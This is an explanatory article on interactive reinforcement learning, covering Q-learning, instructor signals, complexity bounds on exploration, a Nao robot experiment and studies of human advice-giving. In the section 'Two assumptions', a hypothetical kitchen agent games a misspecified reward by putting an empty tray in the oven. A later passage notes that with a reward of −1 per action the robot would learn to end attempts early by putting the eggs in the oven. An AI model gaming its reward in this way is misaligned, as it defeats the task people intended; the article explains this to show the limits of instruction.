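# Interactive reinforcement learning: how a human expert's instructions speed up an agent's learning, and where they fail

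## What interactive reinforcement learning is

Interactive reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error with a person's help. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical score from its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. The person, or instructor, adds information missing from the score by telling the agent which action to take now, which ones to avoid, or whether its last action was good. This help is mainly meant to speed up learning. An agent that learns a video game by itself may need millions of training samples, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019).

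The instructor needs some knowledge of the task but does not have to know anything about machine learning. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) describes the field's long-term goal as solving complex tasks with feedback from non-experts.

### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes Sophie's Kitchen, a small video game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. The robot has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven.

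A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In the kitchen, it covers where the robot and each object are, and whether the bowl is empty, full of flour or ready to pour. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left, picking up the eggs or using the spoon on the bowl. A transition is the change of state that follows. In the kitchen each action has a fixed result, but in general an action may lead to any of several states, and the transition function gives the probability of each. The environment reward is a number the agent receives with the transition, and it defines the task. For example, putting the eggs in the oven earns −1 and ends the attempt. Together, the states, actions, transition function and reward form a Markov decision process. Even a task as simple as Sophie's Kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in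 each.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Strictly it is a set of probabilities, one for every action the agent could take there. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, but a reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later, and a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much more. The agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

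where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The action value, Q(s, a), is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy would need nothing else. In every state it could simply take the action with the highest value.

### One update of Q-learning

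The agent does not know those values at the start, and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms for the purpose, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in it. The bracket holds the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the previous one. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of that difference is added to the previous estimate.

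Suppose that a finished cake pays a reward of 1, that every other harmless action pays 0, and that all the estimates start at 0. Thomaz and colleagues ran their agent with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, so those figures will do. After a good deal of wandering, the agent happens to be facing the oven with a tray of batter in its hands, and it puts the tray in. The attempt ends there, so no next state adds anything, and the new estimate for that action is

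0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

Some time later the agent is at the table with the tray of batter, and it turns towards the oven. Turning pays nothing. But it leads to a state in which the best action now has an estimate of 0.3, so the estimate for turning becomes

0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675

The agent puts the tray in again, and the estimate for that action rises from 0.3 to 0.51. With many more successes, the two estimates approach 1 and 0.75. The effect of the reward spreads backwards through the recipe by roughly one action per success, until even the first step has a value above zero.

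### Why the search is slow

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would repeat the first thing that worked and might never find anything better, so agents also have to explore. Under a common rule, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. If ε is 0.1, about one choice in ten is random.

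Before the first reward arrives, though, all the estimates are equal, so the agent has no best action to exploit and acts at random. If the reward is sparse, meaning it comes only when the agent completes the task, this can last a very long time, because most attempts teach the agent nothing. Lin (1993), in a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning for robots, described learning from sparse and delayed rewards as hard and generally slow.

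In a task with exactly one correct sequence of ten actions and four choices at each step, an agent that chooses at random will find the sequence about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly one in a million. If someone names the right action at five of the steps, the odds improve to one in 4⁵, or one in 1,024. Real tasks often allow more than one correct sequence (the robot can add the eggs before the flour), but the probabilities at each step still multiply, and each correct hint removes one factor.

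### Adding an instructor

With an instructor present, the agent still begins each step by observing the state. The instructor, watching the same scene, sends an instruction or stays silent. The agent usually follows the instruction if there is one, and otherwise acts on its own estimates. The environment then returns a reward and a new state, and the agent updates its estimates.

In the simplest version the update rule does not change at all. Q-learning judges the next state by the best action available there, whichever action the agent goes on to take, and so the agent can learn from a move that somebody else picked. If the instructor says "put the tray in the oven" at the right moment, the estimate for that action rises from 0 to 0.3, exactly as it did when the agent stumbled on the action by luck. The instruction has only brought the discovery forward. (SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning,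 uses the action the agent really takes next, so there the instructor's choices do colour the estimates.)

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) divides teaching an agent into showing it what to do, telling it what to do, and rewarding or punishing it. A slightly finer division, into five kinds of signal, is useful in practice. An instruction names the action the agent should take now or should have taken a moment ago. A restriction narrows the available actions without choosing one, as when the instructor limits the robot to the bowl and the spoon. Evaluative feedback marks the last action as good or bad but does not name a better one. In a demonstration, the person performs the task while the agent records it. In a takeover, the person controls the agent directly for part of the agent's own attempt. These signals differ in how much information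 they carry and how much they require of the person.

Terminology varies between papers. In *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) found that "advice" had meant everything from general constraints to recorded demonstrations. They limit the word to signals that a teacher can send without executing the task, which excludes demonstrations and, by the same test, takeovers. Their "guidance", in its most specific sense, is the same as a restriction, as described in the previous paragraph. They also distinguish instructions, which come before the action, from corrections, which come after it. Both name an action, but the difference matters for timing.

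Consistency is the probability that a signal agrees with the best action. If an instructor with a consistency of 90 per cent names all ten actions in the ten-step task, and one wrong move spoils the attempt, only about 35 per cent of attempts succeed. Shaping means changing the agent's reward, values or policy with information from the instructor. The word used to refer mainly to giving intermediate rewards, and some papers still use it that way.

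### Imitation and preference learning

Imitation learning also depends on a person who knows the task, but it needs no reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* presents the standard version as a Markov decision process without a reward function. The agent records what the person did in each state. It can then copy those choices directly (behavioural cloning), or estimate a reward function from them and train on that (inverse reinforcement learning).

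Copying works well when the person is good at the task and can record plenty of examples. Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate, and good recordings are expensive. The survey points out that people can often judge a performance they could not give themselves, which is a major reason to use other kinds of guidance. Unlike an agent that only clones behaviour, an interactive agent can also check its instructor's guidance against the environment reward. It can discover that an instruction was poor and, with enough exploration, may become better at the task than its instructor.

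Learning from human preferences is used when there is no usable reward. A person repeatedly compares two samples of behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to the sort of behaviour people picked, and the agent trains to raise its score. In interactive reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward usually exists already and the person helps the agent reach it.

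Interactive reinforcement learning usually includes a reward from the environment, but the boundary is blurred. TAMER, a framework that Knox and colleagues developed, trains an agent on a person's live rewards and punishments and doesn't need an environment reward. Most people in the field would still call that interactive. The environment reward matters for the argument about speed, however, because only an agent that has one can keep improving after the instructor leaves.

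### From the Advice Taker to Sophie's Kitchen

The hope of teaching a machine by talking to it is about as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "Advice Taker", a program that a person could improve just by telling it things. The proposal concerned logic and did not involve rewards.

Around the start of the 1980s, Hayes-Roth, Klahr and Mostow described advice-taking in more detail in *Advice-Taking and Knowledge Refinement*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. Najar and Chetouani summarise the framework in five steps: the system requests or receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, turns that into a usable form, integrates the result with what it already knows, and judges how useful the advice was. The third step, called operationalisation, is hard because advice often leaves the specific action open. A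 card player told to "avoid taking points", for example, still has to work out which card to play. The earliest working system played cards, and its designers had to write their advice as expressions in the programming language LISP.

In Clouse and Utgoff's *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (1992), a human teacher decided when to step in during learning and named an action, which the agent took immediately. Operationalising this advice, or turning it into something the agent can use, is nearly trivial because the advice is already an action, but each piece of advice applies to only one moment. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, who wanted to coach simulated soccer players in English, contrasted this in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004) with advice that tells the agent how to act from then on whenever certain conditions hold.

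Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, had already built a system for that longer-lasting kind of advice. An observer watched a Q-learning agent and could offer advice at any time in a simple programming language. Under one rule, the agent moved east and then north if an enemy was near to the west and an obstacle was near to the north. Later rewards kept refining these rules, so the agent did not have to obey them forever. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at any stage of training, and further advice could add to them.

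Thomaz and colleagues used Sophie's Kitchen to study a different question, how ordinary people behave when asked to teach. They had 18 people train the robot with a mouse by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. The instructions said that these were feedback messages and that participants could not tell the robot what to do. Participants could attach a reward to a particular object, but the learning algorithm ignored that detail. All but one of the 18 taught the robot the task. But 15 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which made no sense as praise for anything the robot had done. They were indicating what it should use next. The algorithm could not interpret the hint and credited the reward to the robot's latest action.

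Thomaz and Breazeal's study is the best early evidence that people try to give instructions unprompted, even through a channel that cannot convey them, although the sample was small, with 18 people playing one game. Thomaz and Breazeal later modified the robot so that people could direct its next action as well as reward its last one.

### Two assumptions

All of this work assumes that the instructor knows something useful about the best action. Maclin and Shavlik qualified their reported gains with the phrase "given good advice". This condition matters because instructions no better than chance add nothing to random exploration, and an instructor who is reliably wrong can steer the agent away from the reward for as long as the agent obeys.

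It also assumes that the environment reward describes the task people want done. Instructions help the agent reach the reward sooner, but they do not correct the reward. Suppose the kitchen task gave a reward of 1 whenever the tray went into the oven, with or without batter. An instructor could teach the agent the full recipe, and the agent would receive the reward. But by exploring, it would eventually find a shorter route: pick up the empty tray, turn to the oven, put it in. With a discount factor of 0.75, the first action of that three-step route is worth about 0.56, while the first action of a fifteen-step recipe is worth about 0.02. An agent following its own estimates would therefore choose the shorter route and put the empty tray in the oven.

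## Judging whether the search is large enough to need an instructor

Instruction takes an expert's time, and many tasks do not need it. The need for an instructor depends mainly on how long the agent would search before its first reward without help. That search time depends on the length of the task, the number of choices at each step and, less obviously, what the agent can learn from a failed attempt.

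### Length and choice

Suppose that a task takes six correct actions in a row, that the agent has ten choices at each step, and that the only reward comes at the end. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 10⁶, or a million, attempts. Now an instructor restricts it to three choices at each step and always keeps the right one among them. The agent still chooses at random, but it succeeds about once in 3⁶, or 729, attempts. The instructor has not named a single action, and the search is about 1,370 times shorter. (A restriction that leaves out the right action at even one step makes the task impossible for as long as the agent obeys.)

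An instructor saves more attempts as the task gets longer. A twelve-step task takes a trillion attempts to search without an instructor and 531,441 with one. The number of steps matters more than the number of choices at each step. Doubling the choices from ten to twenty makes a six-step search 64 times longer, while keeping ten choices and doubling the steps to twelve makes it a million times longer.

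All this treats an attempt as a single sequence of actions that is either right or wrong. In most tasks an agent can wander back after a wrong turn, so counting sequences gives the wrong answer.

### A random walk to the goal

Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how long Q-learning takes when the agent can make mistakes and recover from them. In this model, the reward is 1 for entering the goal state and 0 otherwise, and all estimates start at 0. Every action has a fixed result that some other action can undo. No state is more than k steps from the goal. States fewer than k steps away all have the same mix of actions: a fixed number lead one step closer to the goal, a fixed number lead one step farther away, and the rest leave the distance unchanged. At k steps, the actions that would lead farther away also leave the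 distance unchanged.

The agent chooses at random until it first reaches the goal, because the estimates all stay at 0 before then. The mix of actions is the same everywhere, so only the distance to the goal matters, and the search becomes a random walk along a line.

Take an agent that starts ten steps from the goal and has a 0.55 chance of stepping away and a 0.45 chance of stepping closer. Let D(j) be the expected number of steps it needs to get from distance j to distance j − 1. It always spends one step. If that step goes the wrong way, the agent has to come back from j + 1 to j and then start again, so

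D(j) = 1 + 0.55 [D(j + 1) + D(j)]

which rearranges to

D(j) = (1 / 0.45) [1 + 0.55 D(j + 1)]

At the greatest distance the agent cannot move further away, so D(k) is 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2 steps. D(k − 1) is about 4.9 steps and D(k − 2) about 8.3. The values keep rising towards the goal because an agent near the goal has more room to move away from it.

The whole search takes D(10) + D(9) + … + D(1) steps. If k is 20, that is about 2,500. If k is 50, it is about 1.08 million, although the goal is still only ten steps away. In general, with p for the chance of stepping away, q = 1 − p for the chance of stepping closer and i for the starting distance, the sum is

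[p / (p − q)²] (p / q)^(k − i) [(p / q)^i − 1] − i / (p − q)

The term that does the damage is (p / q)^(k − i). Here p / q is 11/9, so each extra unit of k makes the search about 22 per cent longer. Small changes in p make an enormous difference:

| Chance of stepping away | Expected steps, k = 20 | Expected steps, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 310 | 910 |
| 0.55 | 2,534 | 1.08 million |

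When the odds slightly favour the goal, the search takes at most 100 steps on average, however large the space. At even odds, the number of steps grows in proportion to k, and when the odds are against the goal, it grows exponentially. Whitehead thought that the odds are usually against the goal in real tasks. For example, a robot fitting engine parts together at random is much more likely to do something useless or harmful than something helpful, because the parts have to go on in roughly one order.

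These figures are also a lower bound on learning, since they count only the steps to the first reward.

### What a critic adds

Whitehead then gave the agent a critic, who watches and gives evaluative feedback, positive after a good action and negative after any other. The agent keeps a running average of the critic's signals for each state and action, separate from its ordinary estimates, and picks the action with the highest sum of the two. If the critic responds to a fraction c of the agent's actions, the expected search takes at most

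(k / c) × (number of states) × (actions per state)

steps. This is no longer exponential in k as long as the number of states isn't, but it is a loose bound. Suppose that each state has 20 actions (11 leading away and 9 leading closer), that there are 2k² states, and that the critic responds every time. The bound is then 320,000 steps at k = 20, far more than the 2,500 that the agent needs by itself. At k = 50 it is 5 million, still above the unaided figure. Only in bigger spaces does the guarantee become useful: at k = 100 it is 40 million steps, against about 25 billion without help.

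The bound is so loose because the critic's comment reaches the agent only after it has moved to another state, where the comment is no use. If the agent can undo a bad action at once, it needs an average of 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2, tries at each distance to find an action that leads closer. The successful try takes one step, and the other 1.2 take two steps each, one to make the mistake and one to reverse it. That comes to about 3.4 steps for each unit of distance, or 34 steps for the whole search, regardless of k.

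Starting over also works, though less efficiently. If the agent restarts from the same place after ten steps without success, the corresponding bound is about 222 steps, whatever the size of the space. In a real task, an undo or a quick reset may help as much as the critic.

An instructor who names the action avoids the delay. In the random walk, a few instructions might be enough. If the instructor names a good action at one step in five, chosen at random, and the agent obeys, the chance of stepping away falls from 0.55 to 0.44. Because that is below one half, the expected search stays under 84 steps at any k.

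Whitehead also considered agents that learn by watching others. When equally ignorant agents share their experience, they find the goal faster in proportion to their number, but the search time is still exponential. If an agent instead watches one skilled performer while working on the same task, and restarts when lost, its search time no longer depends on the size of the space.

### Exploring without a person

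The exponential result holds only if the agent learns nothing from failure. Two years later, *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that a simple change to the reward or the starting estimates removes the problem without human help.

One way is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every action. Suppose that all the estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 1 and there is no discounting. The first time the agent tries an action, its estimate falls to −1. When the agent returns to that state, it picks an untried action, because those estimates are still 0. Once it has tried every action there, the best estimate in that state is −1, and the estimates for actions leading to it fall to −2. The agent gradually turns away from places it has already searched. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, proved that in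 deterministic tasks where the agent can always still reach the goal, this version of Q-learning reaches it in a number of steps at worst proportional to n³, where n is the number of states.

The other way is to leave the reward unchanged and start every estimate at 1, as if each action led straight to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.75 and a learning rate of 1, the estimate for an action that doesn't reach the goal drops to 0.75, and the agent tries something else next time. The bound is of the same order. Lim and DeJong found in an experiment that optimistic starting estimates sped up learning exponentially on a simple test problem.

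Optimistic estimates are safer when an attempt can end in failure. If every action in Sophie's Kitchen gave a reward of −1, the robot could lose less by putting the eggs in the oven, which ends the attempt immediately, than by working through a fifteen-step recipe, and it would learn to do that. Koenig's proof does not cover this case because its tasks have no failures that end an attempt.

In the six-step task, the instructor's restriction to three choices helps much less if the agent remembers what it has tried. If every wrong action sends the agent back to the start, and it can tell how many steps it has completed, an agent that chooses at random needs about a million attempts. An agent that records what it has tried makes at most nine mistakes at each of the six steps, so it succeeds by the 55th attempt. With the restriction, it succeeds by the 13th. The restriction therefore makes its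 search about four times shorter, compared with 1,370 times for the random search.

Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* uses a chain of this kind to show why ε-greedy exploration can fail. With S states and A actions, this method may need on the order of A^S tries. Delayed Q-learning needs a number of tries roughly proportional to S × A, ignoring the task's length and the accuracy required. No algorithm can do better in the worst case without outside information, because the agent may have to try every action in every state.

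Some of that information can come from the designer before training starts. Koenig and Simmons showed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that knowing the layout of the state space lowers the bounds further. An agent can also build its own map as it goes. Their *Exploration with and without a Map* describes a family of tasks where a map reduces the worst case from order n³ to order n². But they also prove that, across all tasks, no method that starts without knowing what its actions do can beat the n³ bound. In the hard cases, the agent can plan only through the part of the map it has already filled in.

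Whitehead's analysis is therefore weaker evidence for needing an instructor than its exponential figures make it appear. If the agent in the 50-step space is still wandering at random after a million steps, the easiest remedy is probably to change how it explores.

### When there are too many states to visit

Directed exploration also takes longer when there are more states. In the previous version of the six-step task, a wrong action led back to a familiar state. Suppose instead that each action leads to a new state, so that every sequence of six ends in a different state and only one of them gives a reward. The agent now has a million end states to search, and keeping a record only saves it from visiting one twice. Restricting the agent to three choices at each step leaves 729 end states, so the restriction regains its full advantage.

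A task described by 30 yes-or-no facts can have about a billion states, so a bound proportional to S × A, the number of states times the number of actions, is of little use. The agent has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it hasn't. It commonly does this by describing each state with d numerical features and estimating the state's value as a weighted sum of them, so it learns d weights instead of a billion separate values.

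That does not guarantee a short search. In some tasks, every algorithm needs exponentially many samples, even if some set of weights gives the best policy's values exactly and the agent has a simulator it can start in any state. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examines how much an expert would help. In any state it reaches, the agent can ask which action the expert would take. It explores mostly by itself and tries to do about as well as the expert.

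The DELPHI algorithm first picks the most optimistic set of weights that agrees with everything the expert has said so far, then tests those weights. At each state, the agent tries every action repeatedly, going back each time, and looks for one whose average reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current state. If it finds one, it takes that action and moves on. It asks the expert only if no action fits, which means the weights are wrong. It then measures what the expert's action does and discards all the weights that disagree with the result. When several complete runs turn up no contradiction, the optimistic prediction is roughly true, and the agent's policy is about as good as the expert's or better.

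The number of questions stays small because each answer adds a linear equation that the earlier answers did not imply, and with d weights there can be at most d + 1 of those. With 20 features and perfect measurements, the agent would ask at most 21 questions. Noise in real measurements adds a factor that grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. The number of questions does not depend on the length of the task, whereas the earlier imitation methods that Amortila and colleagues use for comparison need more expert data for longer tasks.

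Some tasks provably require on the order of √d questions to the expert, even with any polynomial amount of exploration. In the tasks used to prove this, the agent has to find a hidden string of bits and can change only one bit at a time, so each answer reveals only one bit. By contrast, a single question solves most older examples of exponentially hard tasks, because they hide one correct action among an enormous number of useless ones and the expert can point to it. This suggests that instructions help most when the agent has a very large number of actions to choose from at a single step.

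The result establishes that a few answers from an expert can replace an exponential amount of searching, but the guarantee is far from practical. The agent has to be able to return to the state it has just left, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible on a robot. The features have to fit the expert's values closely. The amount of exploration, although polynomial, grows with the fifth power of the number of steps. For 20 features, 50 steps, ten actions and an allowed error of 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹⁶ interactions, even before constants.

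*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an agent that chooses from a fixed set of policies and can ask for the expert's value of any action in any state. If the set includes the expert's own policy, a few questions can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If it doesn't, access to the expert does not improve the general guarantee. For example, an instructor might decide when to stop stirring by looking at the colour of the batter, while the agent's policies depend only on where the objects are. The agent can follow each instruction when it is given, but it cannot adopt the instructor's rule. The agent also needs to explore, because learning from questions alone would require on the order of one answer for every combination of state and action.

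### A test on a robot

The theory implies that an instructor helps more as the state space grows. Suay and Chernova (2011) tested this directly in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They taught a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to photograph a magnetic object on a table, pick it up and drop it into the correct one of two cups. Suay's thesis (2016) gives a full account.

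The robot had eleven actions and used Q-learning, with the same learning rate and discount factor that Thomaz and colleagues used in Sophie's Kitchen. The teacher provided all of the reward by scoring the robot's actions between −1 and 1 through a webcam view. In half of the trials, the teacher could also click on a region of the picture to limit the robot's next action to those connected with that region. At least two options always remained, so the click restricted the robot's choice without instructing it to take a particular action. Training ended when the robot sorted three objects into each cup without help.

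In the small version of the task, the robot described an object only as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the large version it used four visual measurements, which gave 6,480. These are the averages for each condition:

| | Small, restricted | Small, unrestricted | Large, restricted | Large, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 14 | 18 | 31 | 55 |
| Actions taken | 82 | 135 | 201 | 367 |
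| States visited | 11 | 22 | 43 | 69 |

Restrictions cut the training time by 22 per cent in the small space and 44 per cent in the large one. (The thesis gives 28 per cent for the small space, which seems to come from dividing the four minutes saved by the reduced time of 14 minutes instead of the original 18.) The number of actions fell by 39 per cent in the small space and 45 per cent in the large one, a much smaller difference. The number of states visited fell more in the small space (48 per cent) than in the large one (38 per cent).

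Part of the difference in time comes from the pace of the sessions. In the small space, the robot took about 10 seconds per action with restrictions and 8 without, so the teaching may have used up some of the time it saved. In the large space, the pace was nearly the same with or without restrictions.

Suay concludes that the benefit of guidance increases with the size of the state space. The training times are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence, because there were only three trials in each condition and two sizes of space, and Suay was the teacher throughout. Size was also not the only difference between the spaces, since small changes in an object's position could change its description in the large one. And because the teacher rewarded and punished the robot in every trial, the experiment measures what restrictions add to evaluative feedback, not how a robot with a teacher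 compares with one that has none. Suay expected a similar benefit from guidance as the number of actions grows but did not test it, although the six-step example and the work on expert queries both suggest that instructions should help most when there are many actions to choose from.

Later papers cite the experiment for a broader claim. For example, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) cites it when explaining that advice speeds up learning by reducing the search space. In the experiment, the robot visited less of the space, but the space itself stayed the same size.

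The large space had 18 times as many states as the small one, but the unrestricted robot visited only about three times as many states there and took about three times as long. It visited 69 of the 6,480 possible states, or about 1 per cent. A designer who counts states by multiplying out the features of a task can therefore greatly overestimate how much the agent has to search.

### The cost of a step

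Whether a search is too long depends on how much time each step takes. Suay's robot took an average of 9.8 seconds per action in one condition. At that speed, the 2,500-step random walk would take about seven hours and the 1.08-million-step walk about four months. With a critic and an undo, the 34 steps would take less than six minutes. A simulator that runs a thousand steps a second would finish the million-step walk in 18 minutes, so an instructor would be unnecessary.

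A designer seldom knows k or the chance of stepping away, but can let the untrained agent run and count how often it reaches the reward. If it fails in all 300 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 1 in 100 (about 95 per cent confidence). It then makes sense to repeat the trial with optimistic starting estimates, or another form of directed exploration, before asking a person to watch. If the agent still doesn't reach the reward in the time available, and most of the states it reaches are new, more exploration of the same kind is unlikely to be enough.

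## Choosing what the instructor says and how the agent understands it

If the agent cannot find the reward by itself in a reasonable time, the designer has to choose what signal the instructor will send. The agent also needs a way to turn that signal into an action, which is trivial for a key press and much harder for a sentence.

### What each signal tells the agent

When a state has eight possible actions and only one is right, an instruction that names the right action carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, because picking one option out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers. Right-or-wrong feedback carries a single bit, as Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*.

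A yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. The agent's first guess among the eight actions has a seven-in-eight chance of being wrong, and a "wrong" rules out only one action, so the first answer carries about 0.54 bits on average. An agent that never repeats a rejected action needs 4.5 tries on average, counting the successful one. Restricting the choice provides more information than a yes-or-no answer but less than naming the correct action. If the instructor cuts the eight actions to two, that provides 2 bits, and the agent needs 1.5 tries on average.

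| Signal | What the agent learns | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Whether the action it tried was right | Judge the result |
| Restriction | A short list that includes the right action | Know which actions are plausible |
| Instruction | The right action, before it acts | Know the answer in time |
| Correction | The right action, after it has acted | Know the answer, with longer to think |
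| If-then rule | The right action in every state that meets a condition | Work out when the advice applies |
| Demonstration | The right action at every step of one run | Perform the whole task |

Corrections suit tasks in which mistakes do little harm and the agent will soon be back in the same state. They are less useful when a mistake can't be undone, for example once the eggs are in the oven. A demonstration of a fifteen-step recipe, with eight actions to choose from at each step, carries 45 bits, but they all concern one path, so the agent doesn't learn how to recover from a wrong turn. A takeover can teach recovery because the person starts from wherever the agent has got to, though people use takeovers mainly with robots. A rule can apply to states that the person has never thought about, which makes it attractive but also dangerous, since a bad rule is wrong in all of them.

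### What people do when they teach

In Sophie's Kitchen, people used rewards to hint at the next action. Bignold and Cruz's team compared evaluative feedback with instructions directly. They asked 20 university students with no experience of machine learning to help an agent with the mountain car, a standard test problem. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving.

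Ten students judged the agent's last action as right or wrong. The other ten told it to go left or right next. At each step they had half a second to press a key, and they could also do nothing. They stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they had had enough. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the averages:

| | Judged the last action | Named the next action |
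|---|---|---|
| Advice that was correct | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps on which they gave advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |

The students who named actions also gave advice on more than twice as many steps in total as the other group, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the time they had spent.

The judgements were about as accurate as coin flips, so on average they told the agent practically nothing. The students knew the task, because the researchers had explained the solution to them beforehand. Bignold and colleagues suspect that their judgements came too late. An untrained agent picks actions almost at random, so a "wrong" that arrives one step late is applied to a different action. Advice such as "left" is usually still correct one step later, because the best action seldom changes between steps. The mistakes of the group that named actions clustered in the middle of the valley, where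 the best action does change, which fits this explanation. The judges were also lenient, with about 66 per cent of their judgements positive, in line with Thomaz and Breazeal's finding that people prefer rewarding to punishing.

The gap in accuracy is far too large to be chance, even with ten people in each group. The gap in the share of steps is less certain, with a p-value of 0.11. It counts as significant under the paper's threshold of 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of another of its results. The task also favours instructions. There were only two directions to choose from, a late instruction was usually still right, and students who already knew the solution could not benefit from the main advantage of evaluative feedback, which is that people can give it without knowing the solution. In a recipe, where the right action changes at almost every step, a late instruction could be as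 misleading as a late judgement.

The study did not measure how fast the agents learned. For evidence on learning speed, it relies on the simulations in Griffith and colleagues' *Policy Shaping*. Those simulations compare different ways of using evaluative feedback, since policy shaping learns from right-or-wrong labels too, but the study describes them as comparing recommended actions with evaluations.

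### From a word to an action

The simplest interpreter is a fixed code, such as one key for left and another for right. The code can also be spoken. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), people steered an agent by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". A second agent learned from praise and criticism, which people could give in their own words, such as "That's great" or "That is a bad idea". Sentiment analysis software, trained on film reviews, classified what they said as positive or negative.

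A parser converts a sentence into a formal command, but many parsers accept only particular words in a particular order. The alternative is to train a network on examples. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, did this for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past moving obstacles. They trained a translation network on sentences describing what a player did and why, paired with the state and the action. On a new map, the agent finds the stored sentence that best fits its current state and uses it to decide which actions to favour.

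The agents given sentences learned faster than ordinary Q-learning on all three test maps. They also learned faster than an agent that had seen the same behaviour without the sentences. This second comparison is more informative because it separates the effect of the language from the effect of watching somebody play. However, the language was artificial, since a grammar had generated the sentences.

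*Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (Tasrin, Al Nahian et al., 2021) replaced them with 1,935 explanations written by online workers. One network generates advice from the screen image, such as "next move forward get around tunnel", and a second uses the advice and the image to score each action. When the game gave only a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for dying, an agent without advice learned to stand still, but advice still improved learning. This time the comparison agent had no human data, so some of the gain may have come from the recorded actions rather than the words.

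### Learning what a gesture means

All these interpreters need a code or a set of labelled examples before training starts. The robot in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) needs neither. It can distinguish gestures and treats each one as an instruction, but it has to learn which action each gesture stands for while it learns the task.

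For every gesture i and action a, the robot keeps a preference, p(i, a), which starts at 0. The probability that the gesture means that action is

Pr(a | i) = e^p(i, a) / Σ e^p(i, b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. The robot keeps the same kind of preference for every state, p(s, a). After it acts, the teacher nods or shakes their head, and the robot changes both preferences by the same amount:

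p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βf

p(i, a) ← p(i, a) + βf

Here f is +1 or −1, and β (beta) is a learning rate, 0.1 in the simulations. If there is an environment reward, the robot also makes the same pair of updates with the prediction error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), in place of f. (V is the robot's estimate of how good a state is.)

Suppose a robot in a maze has four possible moves. In 20 different squares, the teacher made the same gesture, the robot happened to go west, and the teacher nodded. Each square's preference for west is based on only one nod, so it is 0.1, which gives west a probability of 27 per cent, hardly more than chance. The gesture's preference for west is based on all 20 nods, so it is 2, which gives a probability of 71 per cent. When the robot reaches a new square and the teacher makes the gesture, the robot can already tell that west is probably the right move.

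The robot still has to choose between what it has learned about the square and what it has learned about the gesture. It measures its confidence in each as the gap between the two highest probabilities and follows the one with the larger gap. In one of the 20 squares, the gap is 0.03 for the square and 0.61 for the gesture, so the robot follows the gesture. It also counts how often it has seen each gesture in each state and uses the most frequent one, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat an instruction and one misread gesture will not override several correct ones.

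This saves a lot of learning if there are far fewer gestures than states. A robot with 864 states and nine actions would otherwise have to learn 7,776 preferences. With nine gestures it has to learn 81, though it must also record which gesture goes with each state.

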